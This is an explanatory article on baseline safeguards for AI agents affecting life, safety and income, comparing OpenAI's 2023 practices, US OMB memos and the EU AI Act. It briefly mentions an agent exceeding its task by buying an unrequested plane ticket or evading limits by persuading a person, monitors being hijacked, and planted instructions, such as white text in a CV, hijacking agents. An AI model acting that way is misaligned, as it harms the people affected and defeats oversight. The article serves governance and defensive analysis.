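# Minimum safeguards for AI agents that affect life, safety and livelihood

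## What a minimum safeguard for a consequential AI agent is

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools, to reach a goal set by a person. Whereas a chatbot just answers a question, an agent splits its goal into smaller tasks, carries them out by calling other software, and revises its plan based on the results until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of the ways agents fail, adds to its definition that people check on the agent much less often than it acts.

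A consequential AI agent can materially affect a person's life, health, physical safety or income. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed safeguards that every such agent should have, for instance that a doctor must approve a change of medicine, or that staff can switch the agent off at any moment. A baseline is the minimum set of safeguards that an agent of a given kind should have before it goes into use. Baselines differ by kind because the safeguards suited to an agent with access to prescriptions would be excessive for one that reorders printer paper.

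### From advice to action

A clinic might give an AI assistant access to its calendar and patient records, then expand the assistant's job in stages. At first the assistant only suggests appointments, and a receptionist books them. Some months later the assistant books them itself. Finally, it also changes prescriptions, for example by lowering a dose after a blood test.

The underlying model may stay the same throughout, misreading blood tests as often at the end as at the beginning. While the assistant only suggests, the receptionist or a doctor has a chance to catch a bad suggestion. Once it can prescribe, the same misreading produces a wrong dose at the pharmacy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, make the general point that other AI systems produce text or images for people to review, whereas an agent's failure can do harm before anyone can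 intervene. They also judged, in February 2026, that no combination of methods yet ensured the reliability that critical domains need. If they are right, improving the model is not enough, and something outside it has to catch or contain the remaining errors.

An agent that only gives advice can also cause harm, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. If a clinic's receptionist accepts every suggested booking without reading it, the agent is in practice booking the appointments, even though the clinic believes it only gives advice.

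### Life, physical safety and livelihood

Suppose one of the clinic's patients is a bus driver with high blood pressure. If the assistant doubles a dose, or cancels a drug the driver needs, it endangers the driver's life and health. A milder error, such as a new medicine that causes drowsiness, endangers the physical safety of both the driver and the passengers, who never used the assistant and don't know it exists. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) criticizes discussions of AI safety for focusing on a system's direct users and neglecting the people whose lives its decisions affect.

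Livelihood means a person's income and the things it depends on, such as a job or a licence to do it. The driver needs a valid medical certificate to work. If the assistant books the examination for a week after the old certificate expires, the driver loses a week's pay. The assistant needs access only to the calendar to cause this loss. More familiar cases involve software that screens job applicants or decides on medical treatment. According to a California State Assembly analysis, automated decision systems in employment and healthcare can wrongly deny people opportunities and rights.

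So one fairly ordinary agent touches all three stakes, and the humble permission (the calendar) is enough for at least one of them.

### Risk, and the properties that drive it

François and colleagues separate three words that people often use interchangeably. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the assistant's power to change prescriptions. The harm is the bad outcome itself, here an overdose. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. In the simplest version one multiplies them:

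risk = likelihood × severity

Multiplying an error's probability by its severity can mislead. Suppose the assistant double-books one appointment in 100, and the clinic gives this error a severity of 1. The assistant also orders a dangerous dose once in 100,000 prescriptions, with a severity of 1,000. Both products are 0.01, yet no reasonable clinic would treat the two errors alike. A receptionist can fix a double booking with a phone call, but nobody can take back a dose the patient has swallowed. Reversibility, meaning how fully and easily someone can undo an action's effects, therefore needs separate attention.

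Two other properties, action-space and autonomy, describe the agent itself. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), defines action-space as the range of actions an agent can take, which is determined by its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved.

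An agent's autonomy and its action-space can vary independently. An assistant that can search every record in any order, but can't alter any of them, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. One that can write to the prescription system, but must follow a fixed procedure and wait for a doctor at each step, has little autonomy and a larger action-space. Broadly, a larger action-space makes possible failures more severe, and more autonomy makes them more likely. Singapore's framework sorts the two factors the same way.

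### Three ways to draw a risk tier

A risk tier is a class of agents or actions to which the same safeguards apply, and someone has to decide where each tier begins and ends. Syed and colleagues argue that tiers are needed because a scheduling assistant and a clinical agent should not have the same safeguards, and that problems start when an organisation uses the lighter safeguards in a high-stakes setting.

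One option is to set safeguards by field of use. The rule-maker lists sensitive fields, and any agent that works in one of them must meet strict requirements. The EU AI Act mostly works like this. Syed and colleagues define four tiers by the likely consequences of failure, but fill them largely with fields: healthcare and legal systems at the top, HR and financial account management in the second tier, scheduling in the third, and information retrieval at the bottom. A list is useful because a clinic can look itself up before it buys anything, but it is also crude. An assistant that books medical appointments could count as healthcare or as scheduling, which are two tiers apart.

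Drawing the line by an agent's effect on a person comes closer to what people care about. The definition of a consequential agent does this, and the US federal government's rules for its own agencies use the same idea. But somebody must foresee the effect, which can be difficult. Postponing an appointment may be harmless for one patient but delay a cancer diagnosis for another. François and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a hotel and a cab, which seems harmless but could bring a traveller to an unsafe neighbourhood late at night. They add that steps that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination, so a reviewer who looks at each action separately may miss the effect.

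The remaining option is to ignore the field and look at properties of the action, such as whether the agent can write as well as read, whether anyone can undo what it does, and whether it acts alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for their own use, has a rubric with twelve dimensions. One, the authority to act, rises from read-only or advisory, through creating and modifying content, to executing whole transactions. Another runs from fully reversible to irreversible or cascading actions. A more radical proposal, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), looks at the sequence of actions an agent carries out, because a few actions may carry little risk while thousands or millions of optimised ones might not. It is concerned with humanity's survival rather than tasks like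 managing a clinic's calendar, but it also looks at what the agent does rather than the field it works in.

Applied to the clinic, the three methods give different answers:

| What the assistant does | By field of use | By effect on a person | By properties of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests appointments | Healthcare: strict tier | Usually slight, if staff check | Read-only: lowest tier |
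| Books appointments | Healthcare: strict tier | Depends on the patient | Writes, mostly reversible: middle tier |
| Changes prescriptions | Healthcare: strict tier | Possibly grave | Executes, perhaps irreversible: top tier |

Only the last column clearly separates the stages. But the properties of the action can't distinguish the clinic from a hairdresser, because permission to move calendar entries is the same in both places. A rule-maker who wants to make both distinctions has to combine methods.

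### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, December 2023), an early and influential statement of the idea of minimum safeguards, argued that society needs to agree on baseline practices for everyone involved with an agent. In its example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable. The company that built the assistant on that model could have required approval before purchases. The user could have withheld their credit card details, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Since each of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others, and in the worst case the blame falls on someone who had no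 reasonable way to prevent it. With agreed practices, people can check who failed to follow them.

This is why the paper divides duties among developer, deployer and user. They know and control different things. The developer trains the model and so sets its general abilities, the deployer builds and runs the system around it and often knows the use case best, and the user sets the particular goal and may be the only one watching. The authors want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm that goes uncompensated, but they don't fix the shares. For an agent that makes medical diagnoses, they suggest that more responsibility may fall on the doctor who uses it in a hospital, and more on the company behind it if the agent is a consumer app. (Later rules draw the line differently. Under the EU AI Act a vendor that sells the clinic a finished assistant is a "provider",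 the EU's word for developer, and the clinic is the deployer.)

The paper then proposes seven practices and attaches open questions to every one.

**Evaluating suitability for the task.** The deployer or the user should test whether the agent does the job reliably in the conditions it will face. Long tasks make this hard because rare errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a fifty-step task without error only about 60% of the time, if the errors are independent. Shavit and colleagues suggest testing the subtasks separately, starting with high-risk actions, and then testing the whole agent in conditions close to those of real use. They leave open how much testing is sufficient, and which tests the developer should run and which the deployer should.

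**Constraining the action-space and requiring approval.** An agent should need a person's approval before taking some actions, and should be unable to take others at all. A related principle in security engineering, least privilege, is to give the agent only the access its task requires. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a later framework, applies this principle to a clinical agent that can read electronic health records but not write to them. Hard limits of this kind are preventive controls, meant to make the harmful action impossible. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent might get round one by emailing a person and persuading them to do the forbidden thing. Their paper doesn't settle which actions should always need approval, or how to keep people from approving actions without checking them.

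**Setting default behaviours.** Users never state all their preferences, so the developer should build in sensible defaults, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money". When in doubt, the agent should choose the least disruptive action or ask. If two blood tests conflicted, the clinic's assistant would leave the prescription alone and ask the doctor. It is unclear how to weigh defaults that conflict, or who must supply them when the developer never intended the model for this use.

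**Making the agent's activity legible.** Users should be able to see what the agent did and, ideally, why. The deployer can provide a log of actions and the model's written reasoning, though the paper warns that this reasoning sometimes isn't what produced the action. It also suggests as a rule of thumb that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to undo than actions that need approval. In the clinic, bookings could be logged for later review, while prescriptions would wait for a doctor. It remains unclear whether deployers must disclose the reasoning at all, and how a user could pick out the few doubtful actions among hundreds.

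**Automatic monitoring** uses a second AI system to read the agent's reasoning and actions and raise an alarm. It is a detective control, meaning that it detects harm during or after the event. It may double the running cost, it creates privacy problems, and malicious text that hijacks the agent may hijack the monitor too. The hardest open question is how to verify that a monitor catches the agent's mistakes when the two had similar training, or when the agent is much more capable than the monitor.

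**Attributability.** Each running agent could carry an identifier that leads back to a responsible human. A pharmacy might refuse an electronic prescription from an agent without one. The practical questions are how to verify these identifiers when people have strong incentives to forge them, and whether existing institutions, such as the certificate authorities that vouch for websites, could do so.

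**Interruptibility.** The user should always be able to stop the agent and any further agents it has started. Stopping halfway can do damage, though. If the clinic halts its assistant after it has removed the old drug from the record but before it has added the new one, the patient is left with neither. The paper therefore recommends that agents prepare a fallback in advance. It leaves open how to design fallbacks for the broad range of actions an agent might take, and who is responsible for the harm when an agent can't be stopped.

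The list is not a baseline in the strict sense, because it has no risk tiers or thresholds. A clinic could not use it to decide whether its assistant is fit to prescribe. Shavit and colleagues call the practices building blocks that are insufficient on their own, and say that none of them protects an agent from hijacking by attackers. That gap matters because, in a benchmark reported by Syed and colleagues, instructions planted in outside content took over an agent built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in roughly one case in four.

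The paper describes GPT-4 as a system that could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, and agents as a future development. Agents have since gone into wide commercial use, but agreement on how to make them safe has lagged behind. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described the field of AI agents as generally lacking standardised safety practices.

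## The minimum practices for high-impact AI in the US federal government

OpenAI didn't specify which agents need its seven practices, but the US government has a rule for which of its own agencies' AI needs safeguards. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies, sets minimum practices for AI that heavily influences decisions about people's rights or safety. An agency that doesn't follow them must stop using the AI. The practices don't apply to private companies' own use of AI, to intelligence agencies, or to national security systems.

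### The 2024 memorandum

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, created two categories of AI. Safety-impacting AI produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could seriously affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Rights-impacting AI is a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation that significantly affects their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. The categories could overlap, and medical diagnosis was on both lists of examples.

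For either category, agencies had to assess the AI's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Once it was running, they had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year, address new risks, train its operators, provide human oversight and give the public notice. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to check for discrimination, consult the communities affected, tell people when AI led to a decision against them, and offer a human review. Where practicable, people could also opt out and deal with a human instead. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply.

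### One category: high-impact AI

In April 2025, under a new administration, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It merged the two categories into one. AI is now high-impact if an agency uses what it produces as a "principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things:

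- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

OMB also lists fifteen kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, which fall into five rough groups:

- **Physical danger:** safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services and traffic control; robots, vehicles and machines that could badly injure someone; attack and active defence; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; and the design or testing of structures whose failure would be dangerous.
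- **Health care:** medical devices, diagnosis, treatment, the allocation of publicly insured care, and health insurance costs.
- **Income and public services:** applications for federal benefits, loans and public housing, continued eligibility for benefits, fraud detection and penalties; and the hiring, pay, discipline and dismissal of federal employees.
- **Policing, borders and identity:** crime forecasts, identification of suspects, sentencing and parole; risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay; biometric identification in public places; and access to government buildings.
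- **Speech, trade and language:** limits on protected speech; enforcement of sanctions and export controls; and translation that is legally binding or feeds into an agency's decision.

The 2024 list also included elections, child custody and copying a person's voice without consent. A less visible change, to when the presumption applies, probably matters more. In 2024 a listed use carried the presumption if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Now the AI must be a principal basis for the decision. A tool that strongly influences an official's decision without being a principal basis for it could therefore have started inside the tier in 2024 but can start outside it today.

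The presumption has also become easier to rebut. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer, the senior official for AI in each agency, could rebut it, after a documented risk assessment. Now any appropriate official can do so by sending the chief AI officer a written explanation, though the chief AI officer may overrule the decision at any time.

### An agent that suspends a disability payment

Suppose a federal agency pays a monthly disability benefit to people whose earnings stay below a limit. It builds an agent that compares payroll records with the list of recipients every night and suspends payments to anyone it judges to have earned too much. One night the agent mistakes a woman's back pay for new wages and suspends her benefit.

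This agent is high-impact because continued eligibility for benefits is on OMB's list and no person looks at the case, so the agent's judgment is the only basis for the suspension. If the agency had used a simple script that suspends everyone above a fixed figure, the woman would lose the same money, but M-25-21 would not apply because OMB doesn't count software that only follows human-written rules as AI.

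M-25-21 has seven minimum practices. The first is to test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce the risks. The agency could run the agent on a few thousand closed cases where staff had already established the right answer, and count the wrongful suspensions. If a vendor keeps the model secret, the agency has to test it from outside, for example by querying it and observing the outputs. OMB sets no maximum error rate, so an agency that finds that 2% of suspensions are wrong has to decide for itself whether that is acceptable.

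The agency must also complete an impact assessment covering the agent's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the costs, and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the agent reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Requiring that signature partly addresses OpenAI's concern that everyone will blame everyone else. In 2024, OMB also told agencies not to use AI whose benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh its risks, but the current memo has no such test.

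Once the agent is running, the agency must monitor it through testing and periodic human review, where feasible. Monitoring should catch problems such as a large payroll company changing the format of its records, which could multiply wrongful suspensions overnight. OMB no longer requires a fixed yearly review. Operators still need regular training on the particular system, although OMB no longer says the training should address automation bias.

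Human oversight is the practice that matters most for an agent, but OMB words it loosely. Agencies must provide oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", which does not require a caseworker to approve each suspension. Where practicable, the AI must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Here that could be a limit on suspensions per day, or a rule that payments continue for a month after the agent flags a case. OMB reasonably points out that human approval can't be a universal rule because some automatic safety mechanisms must act at once, but suspending a benefit can wait for approval. Under M-24-10 agencies at least had to identify the decisions that AI could not take without additional human oversight.

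Under M-25-21, the woman should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and the agency may use its existing appeals process. The memo dropped the duty to tell her that AI led to the decision, along with the general right to opt out. Benefits law may still entitle her to a letter, but M-25-21 doesn't require the letter to mention the agent. A misread payslip is hard to contest if she doesn't know that software misread it, and such errors can affect many people before appeals correct them, as happened with Michigan's automated benefit fraud system.

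The last practice, feedback from the public, is the least demanding. Where appropriate, the agency must give users and the public a way to comment on the agent, such as a survey or public hearing, and must use their comments.

If the agency skips any of these steps, the woman can't enforce M-25-21 against it, because the memo creates no rights for the public. She would have to rely on other law.

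### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

A chief AI officer may waive one or more practices for a particular system only if a written risk assessment finds that following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The chief AI officer can't delegate this decision, must renew it every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. Some agencies are stricter. At the National Archives, for example, the chief AI officer can grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

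Pilot projects are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. Participants should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. Under this exemption, the benefits agency could try its agent on a few hundred volunteers, but not on everyone in a state for two years.

All other high-impact uses had to comply within 365 days, by 3 April 2026. An agency must safely stop any use that doesn't comply. It must also have a plan for withdrawing a system that performs badly, and must stop using the system if it can't adequately reduce the risk.

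### What agencies reported after the deadline

Later that month, the trade news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes uneven results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed an unfinished independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update. The missing update from Homeland Security is more worrying than most because the department uses a face-recognition app to identify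 people during law enforcement operations.

Other agencies relabelled systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did so with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency with a records system. These changes may well be right, since an office chatbot seldom decides who gets benefits, but they show that an agency can move a system out of the high-impact tier without changing the system.

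For 2025, agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI and classed 12% as high-impact, down from about 16% in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The new definition may not explain all of the drop, because NASA also added about 400 uses, mostly for research, to its list. Agencies also reported 110 uses that fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but that they had judged not to be.

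### Who decides what is high-impact

Critics object mainly to the words "principal basis" and to each agency deciding whether its own systems meet that test. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the 2025 inventory, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thought it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. AI often informs a decision that a person makes, and it can be very hard to tell whether its output was the principal basis. Friedler would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, a question that would be easier to answer but would bring many more systems into the tier.

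The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, took the opposite view in August 2026. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advised that AI that screens résumés or recommends rejecting applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the record and reaches their own conclusion, because the official's reasoning then justifies the decision. If officials merely approve the AI's output, OPM considers the use high-impact whatever the formal procedure. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replied in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that such recommendations will obviously influence who gets a job, yet the tools would not be subject to the minimum practices.

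OPM's distinction is reasonable in principle but difficult to apply. Suppose the benefits agency adds a caseworker who must confirm each suspension. By OPM's logic, the agent may no longer count as high-impact if the caseworker opens every file and writes down independent reasons, but it still counts if the caseworker just clicks "confirm" on 200 suspensions in a morning. The agency has to monitor its caseworkers to know which is happening, but M-25-21 no longer requires any monitoring once the agency has classed the agent as not high-impact. OPM partly addresses this problem for hiring by asking for sampling and quality checks.

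Waivers raise a similar conflict of interest. The chief AI officer, who is responsible under M-25-21 for promoting AI in the agency, also decides when to waive the safeguards. So far this has mattered little. An agency has little need of a waiver if it can reclassify a system as not high-impact, and FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use. The one it described was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that wasn't classed as high-impact.

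The case for leaving these decisions to agencies is that they know their own procedures, and that excessive caution also does harm. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, and OPM found agencies treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. The administration generally favors light regulation, and in a White House (2025) announcement of M-25-21, an official blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for the government's slow adoption of AI. A person who waits months for a disability decision also loses income, and a faster system could help. This argument is convincing for a tool that drafts job advertisements but weaker for one that recommends whom to reject, because testing would take the agency some time, while an undetected fault could keep many people from getting a job.

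### Agents in the federal rules

M-25-21 covers AI agents, although it never mentions them. Its definition of AI includes fully autonomous systems, and the statute it relies on lists an "intelligent software agent" as one kind of AI. But none of its minimum practices address which actions an agent can take. The government's general information security rules govern whether the benefits agent can only suspend payments or can also change bank details.

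Later memoranda have not filled the gap. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers buying truthful, politically neutral language models and doesn't discuss agents. No title on the White House list of OMB memoranda up to June 2026 mentions agents. In August 2026, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) addressed which AI inputs, outputs and audit trails count as federal records, but did not set AI governance policy.

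Officials disagree about how closely people should supervise agents. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would rather let agents do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous network monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, wants to keep humans in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun. M-25-21 leaves each agency to decide what oversight is suitable.

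## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out a list of high-risk uses in law, whereas each US federal agency decides an AI system's tier by judging how much a decision depends on its output. Under the Act, a system is high-risk if its provider (the developer) intends it for a listed use, and the provider must then meet a fixed set of duties before selling it. The Act binds public bodies and private companies, including foreign companies that sell in the EU. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of these duties apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

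High-risk is the second-highest of the Act's four risk levels. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says in its overview *AI Act* that the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Below the high-risk level, some systems face lighter requirements, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, and most AI has no special rules.

### Two routes into the class

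A system can become high-risk through product safety law or through the list of uses in Annex III of the Act.

Under the product route, a system must meet two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, which apply to toys, lifts, medical devices and other goods. That law must also require a third party to assess the product. A safety component is a part that is meant to prevent harm, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that adjusts the flame in a household gas appliance to save energy. It is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, even though safety is not its purpose. AI that only sets the heating schedule is not a safety component, because a fault could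 at most leave the house cold or raise the energy bill.

Annex III covers eight areas and names particular uses in each:

- **Biometrics:** identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, and recognising emotions.
- **Critical infrastructure:** safety components in road traffic, digital networks, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.
- **Education:** admissions, grading, placement, and detection of cheating.
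- **Employment:** recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring, and the allocation of tasks by personal traits or behaviour.
- **Essential services:** public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls.
- **Law enforcement:** for example, judging the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend.
- **Migration:** for example, examining asylum and visa applications.
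- **Justice and democracy:** assisting judges, and influencing elections.

The list is exhaustive. The Commission must review it every year and can add uses, but until it does, the list does not cover a dangerous use that nobody thought of.

Healthcare as such is not one of the eight areas, so booking appointments would not by itself make the clinic's assistant high-risk. Changing prescriptions probably would, through the product route, because EU law treats software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device and generally requires an outside assessment. These rules distinguish between uses more finely than a blanket healthcare category would, but they still don't cover the calendar error that cost the bus driver a week's pay.

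The American agent that suspends disability payments would be high-risk in the EU, because judging eligibility for public benefits is on the list. It would still be high-risk if a caseworker confirmed each suspension. The European Commission writes in the draft guidelines that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems rather than a way to avoid the classification. OPM takes nearly the opposite view of hiring tools in the US. The European rule has a practical advantage here, because people can tell which rules apply without first finding out whether the caseworkers really read the files.

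### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Some software in these areas does little more than clerical work. Article 6(3) therefore lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that meets any one of four conditions. The system may

- perform a narrow procedural task,
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed,
- detect patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
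- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

In recruitment, for example, the Commission's draft exempts systems that schedule interviews or check an applicant's bar membership against the official register. It treats a system that scores or ranks applicants as high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. A system that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications, but not if it decides which qualifications the job needs, because that affects who can get the job.

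The exemption never applies to profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's performance, health, reliability or similar traits. It also does not apply to systems that are high-risk by the product route.

In a draft, the European Commission proposes to assess linked AI systems as a whole, so that a vendor can't escape the rules by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. If an agent reads applications, ranks the applicants and schedules the interviews, the scheduling part loses the exemption it would have had alone. This addresses the problem François and colleagues raised, that harmless steps can do harm in combination. The draft isn't quite consistent about how far the rule goes. One paragraph limits it to linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose, while another could be read as denying the exemption to any component of an agentic system.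 The narrower reading fits the Commission's examples better, because one of them is an exempt interview scheduler that reads calendars, proposes times and sends reminders, which is already close to being an agent.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must write down their reasons before selling the system and register it in a public EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration, but according to the law firm Paul Weiss, Parliament and the member states kept a simplified version after the EU's data protection bodies objected. National authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Much like the US agencies, providers assess themselves and have an interest in the result, but in the EU an outside authority can overrule them.

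### What the provider must do

If a company sells an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and invites the best ten to an interview, Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set the requirements for that agent.

The provider must first set up **risk management**. It has to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. It must test the agent against measures chosen in advance, and repeat the process for as long as the agent is in use. One risk is that the agent marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, which would disadvantage many mothers. The Act sets no limit on how much of this risk may remain, so the provider has to judge what is acceptable.

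Under the **data quality** requirement, training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must look for biases that could lead to discrimination. This suits a company that trains its own model on its own data, but a company that builds an agent on someone else's general-purpose model usually can't inspect the training data. To address this, the Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier promises the information and technical access the provider needs.

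The agent must also keep logs automatically, so that people can trace what happened and notice when something goes wrong. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, so an applicant who complains after a year may find that the record is gone.

The provider must give the deployer clear **instructions for use** that cover the agent's purpose, its accuracy, when it may be risky, and how to oversee it. These matter more than most instructions because they help determine the system's purpose in law.

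**Human oversight** is partly a requirement on design. A person must be able to understand the agent's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The Act names automation bias as something the overseer should stay aware of, which is more than OMB's current memo does. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so the agent could send its ten invitations on its own as long as somebody could effectively supervise it. (Whether supervisors catch errors in practice is a separate, empirical question.)

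Finally, the agent must reach an "appropriate" level of **accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity**. Like the American rules, the Act sets no numerical threshold. The provider states its own accuracy figures in the instructions. The security requirement covers attempts to manipulate the system, a danger for an agent that reads documents from strangers. For example, an applicant could hide an instruction in white text in a CV to make the agent rank that CV first.

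Before sale, the provider documents all this and assesses whether the agent complies with the Act. For most Annex III uses, the provider may do this assessment without an outside examiner. The provider then registers the agent and monitors its performance in use.

These duties are broader than OpenAI's seven practices in some respects, particularly on data, but they barely address which actions an agent may take. The same duties apply to an agent that only ranks applicants and to one that also sends the rejections. A good risk assessment could lead to least privilege, but the Act doesn't require it by name.

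### What the deployer must do

The employer that uses the ranking agent has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If the employer controls the agent's input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and representative. It must also monitor the agent, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents.

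An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. It must also tell applicants that such a system helps make decisions about them. In many cases, a rejected applicant can demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The woman in the American example whose disability payment stopped had no comparable right under OMB's memo.

Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scores or for life and health insurance must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to, even though a hiring decision can affect a person's income more than a loan decision.

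### An office assistant that ranks job applicants

The ranking agent was easy to classify because its maker sold it for ranking. General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Suppose a vendor sells an email assistant that reads the inbox, drafts replies and files attachments. A manager at a small haulage firm tells it to rank the 200 applications in the inbox for a driver's job and send rejections to the bottom 150. Ranking applicants is plainly on the Act's list, but it is less clear whether the assistant is a high-risk system and who owes the Act's duties.

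Classification under the Act starts from a system's intended purpose, defined as the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. If all of these describe an email tool and exclude recruitment, the assistant is not high-risk as sold, even if it is technically capable of recruitment tasks.

Under the European Commission's draft, a vendor can't keep an assistant out of the high-risk category simply by forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service. If the vendor presents the assistant as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms doesn't help if the advertising shows the assistant picking job candidates. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption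 that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it "may set a high bar" for companies that already advertise their products for recruitment or legal research.

The Commission's approach stops vendors from selling a capability while disclaiming it in the small print, but it fits poorly with the text of the Act. The Act separates the intended purpose, which the provider specifies, from foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside that purpose. The draft treats some foreseeable uses as intended because the provider failed to exclude them. A vendor could reasonably argue in court that failing to exclude a use is not the same as specifying it.

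Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk replaces the original vendor as its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The manager's instruction would therefore require the haulage firm to carry out risk management, write the technical documentation and assess conformity for a model whose inner workings it has never seen. The original vendor must ordinarily help with documents and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. If the vendor has excluded recruitment in this way, it has no duty to help, and the firm has little chance of meeting its obligations.

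It is unclear whether one typed instruction changes a system's purpose. Setting up a permanent hiring workflow looks like a change, while a single request looks more like misuse. If it is misuse, the assistant stays outside the high-risk class, and nobody owes the 200 applicants the Act's high-risk protections. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which Paul Weiss expected in the second or third quarter of 2026.

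| How the vendor presents the assistant | Class as sold, under the draft | Who owes the provider's duties for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| For email only, with recruitment excluded throughout | Not high-risk | The haulage firm if it has changed the purpose, otherwise nobody |
| For any office task, with no exclusions | High-risk | The vendor |
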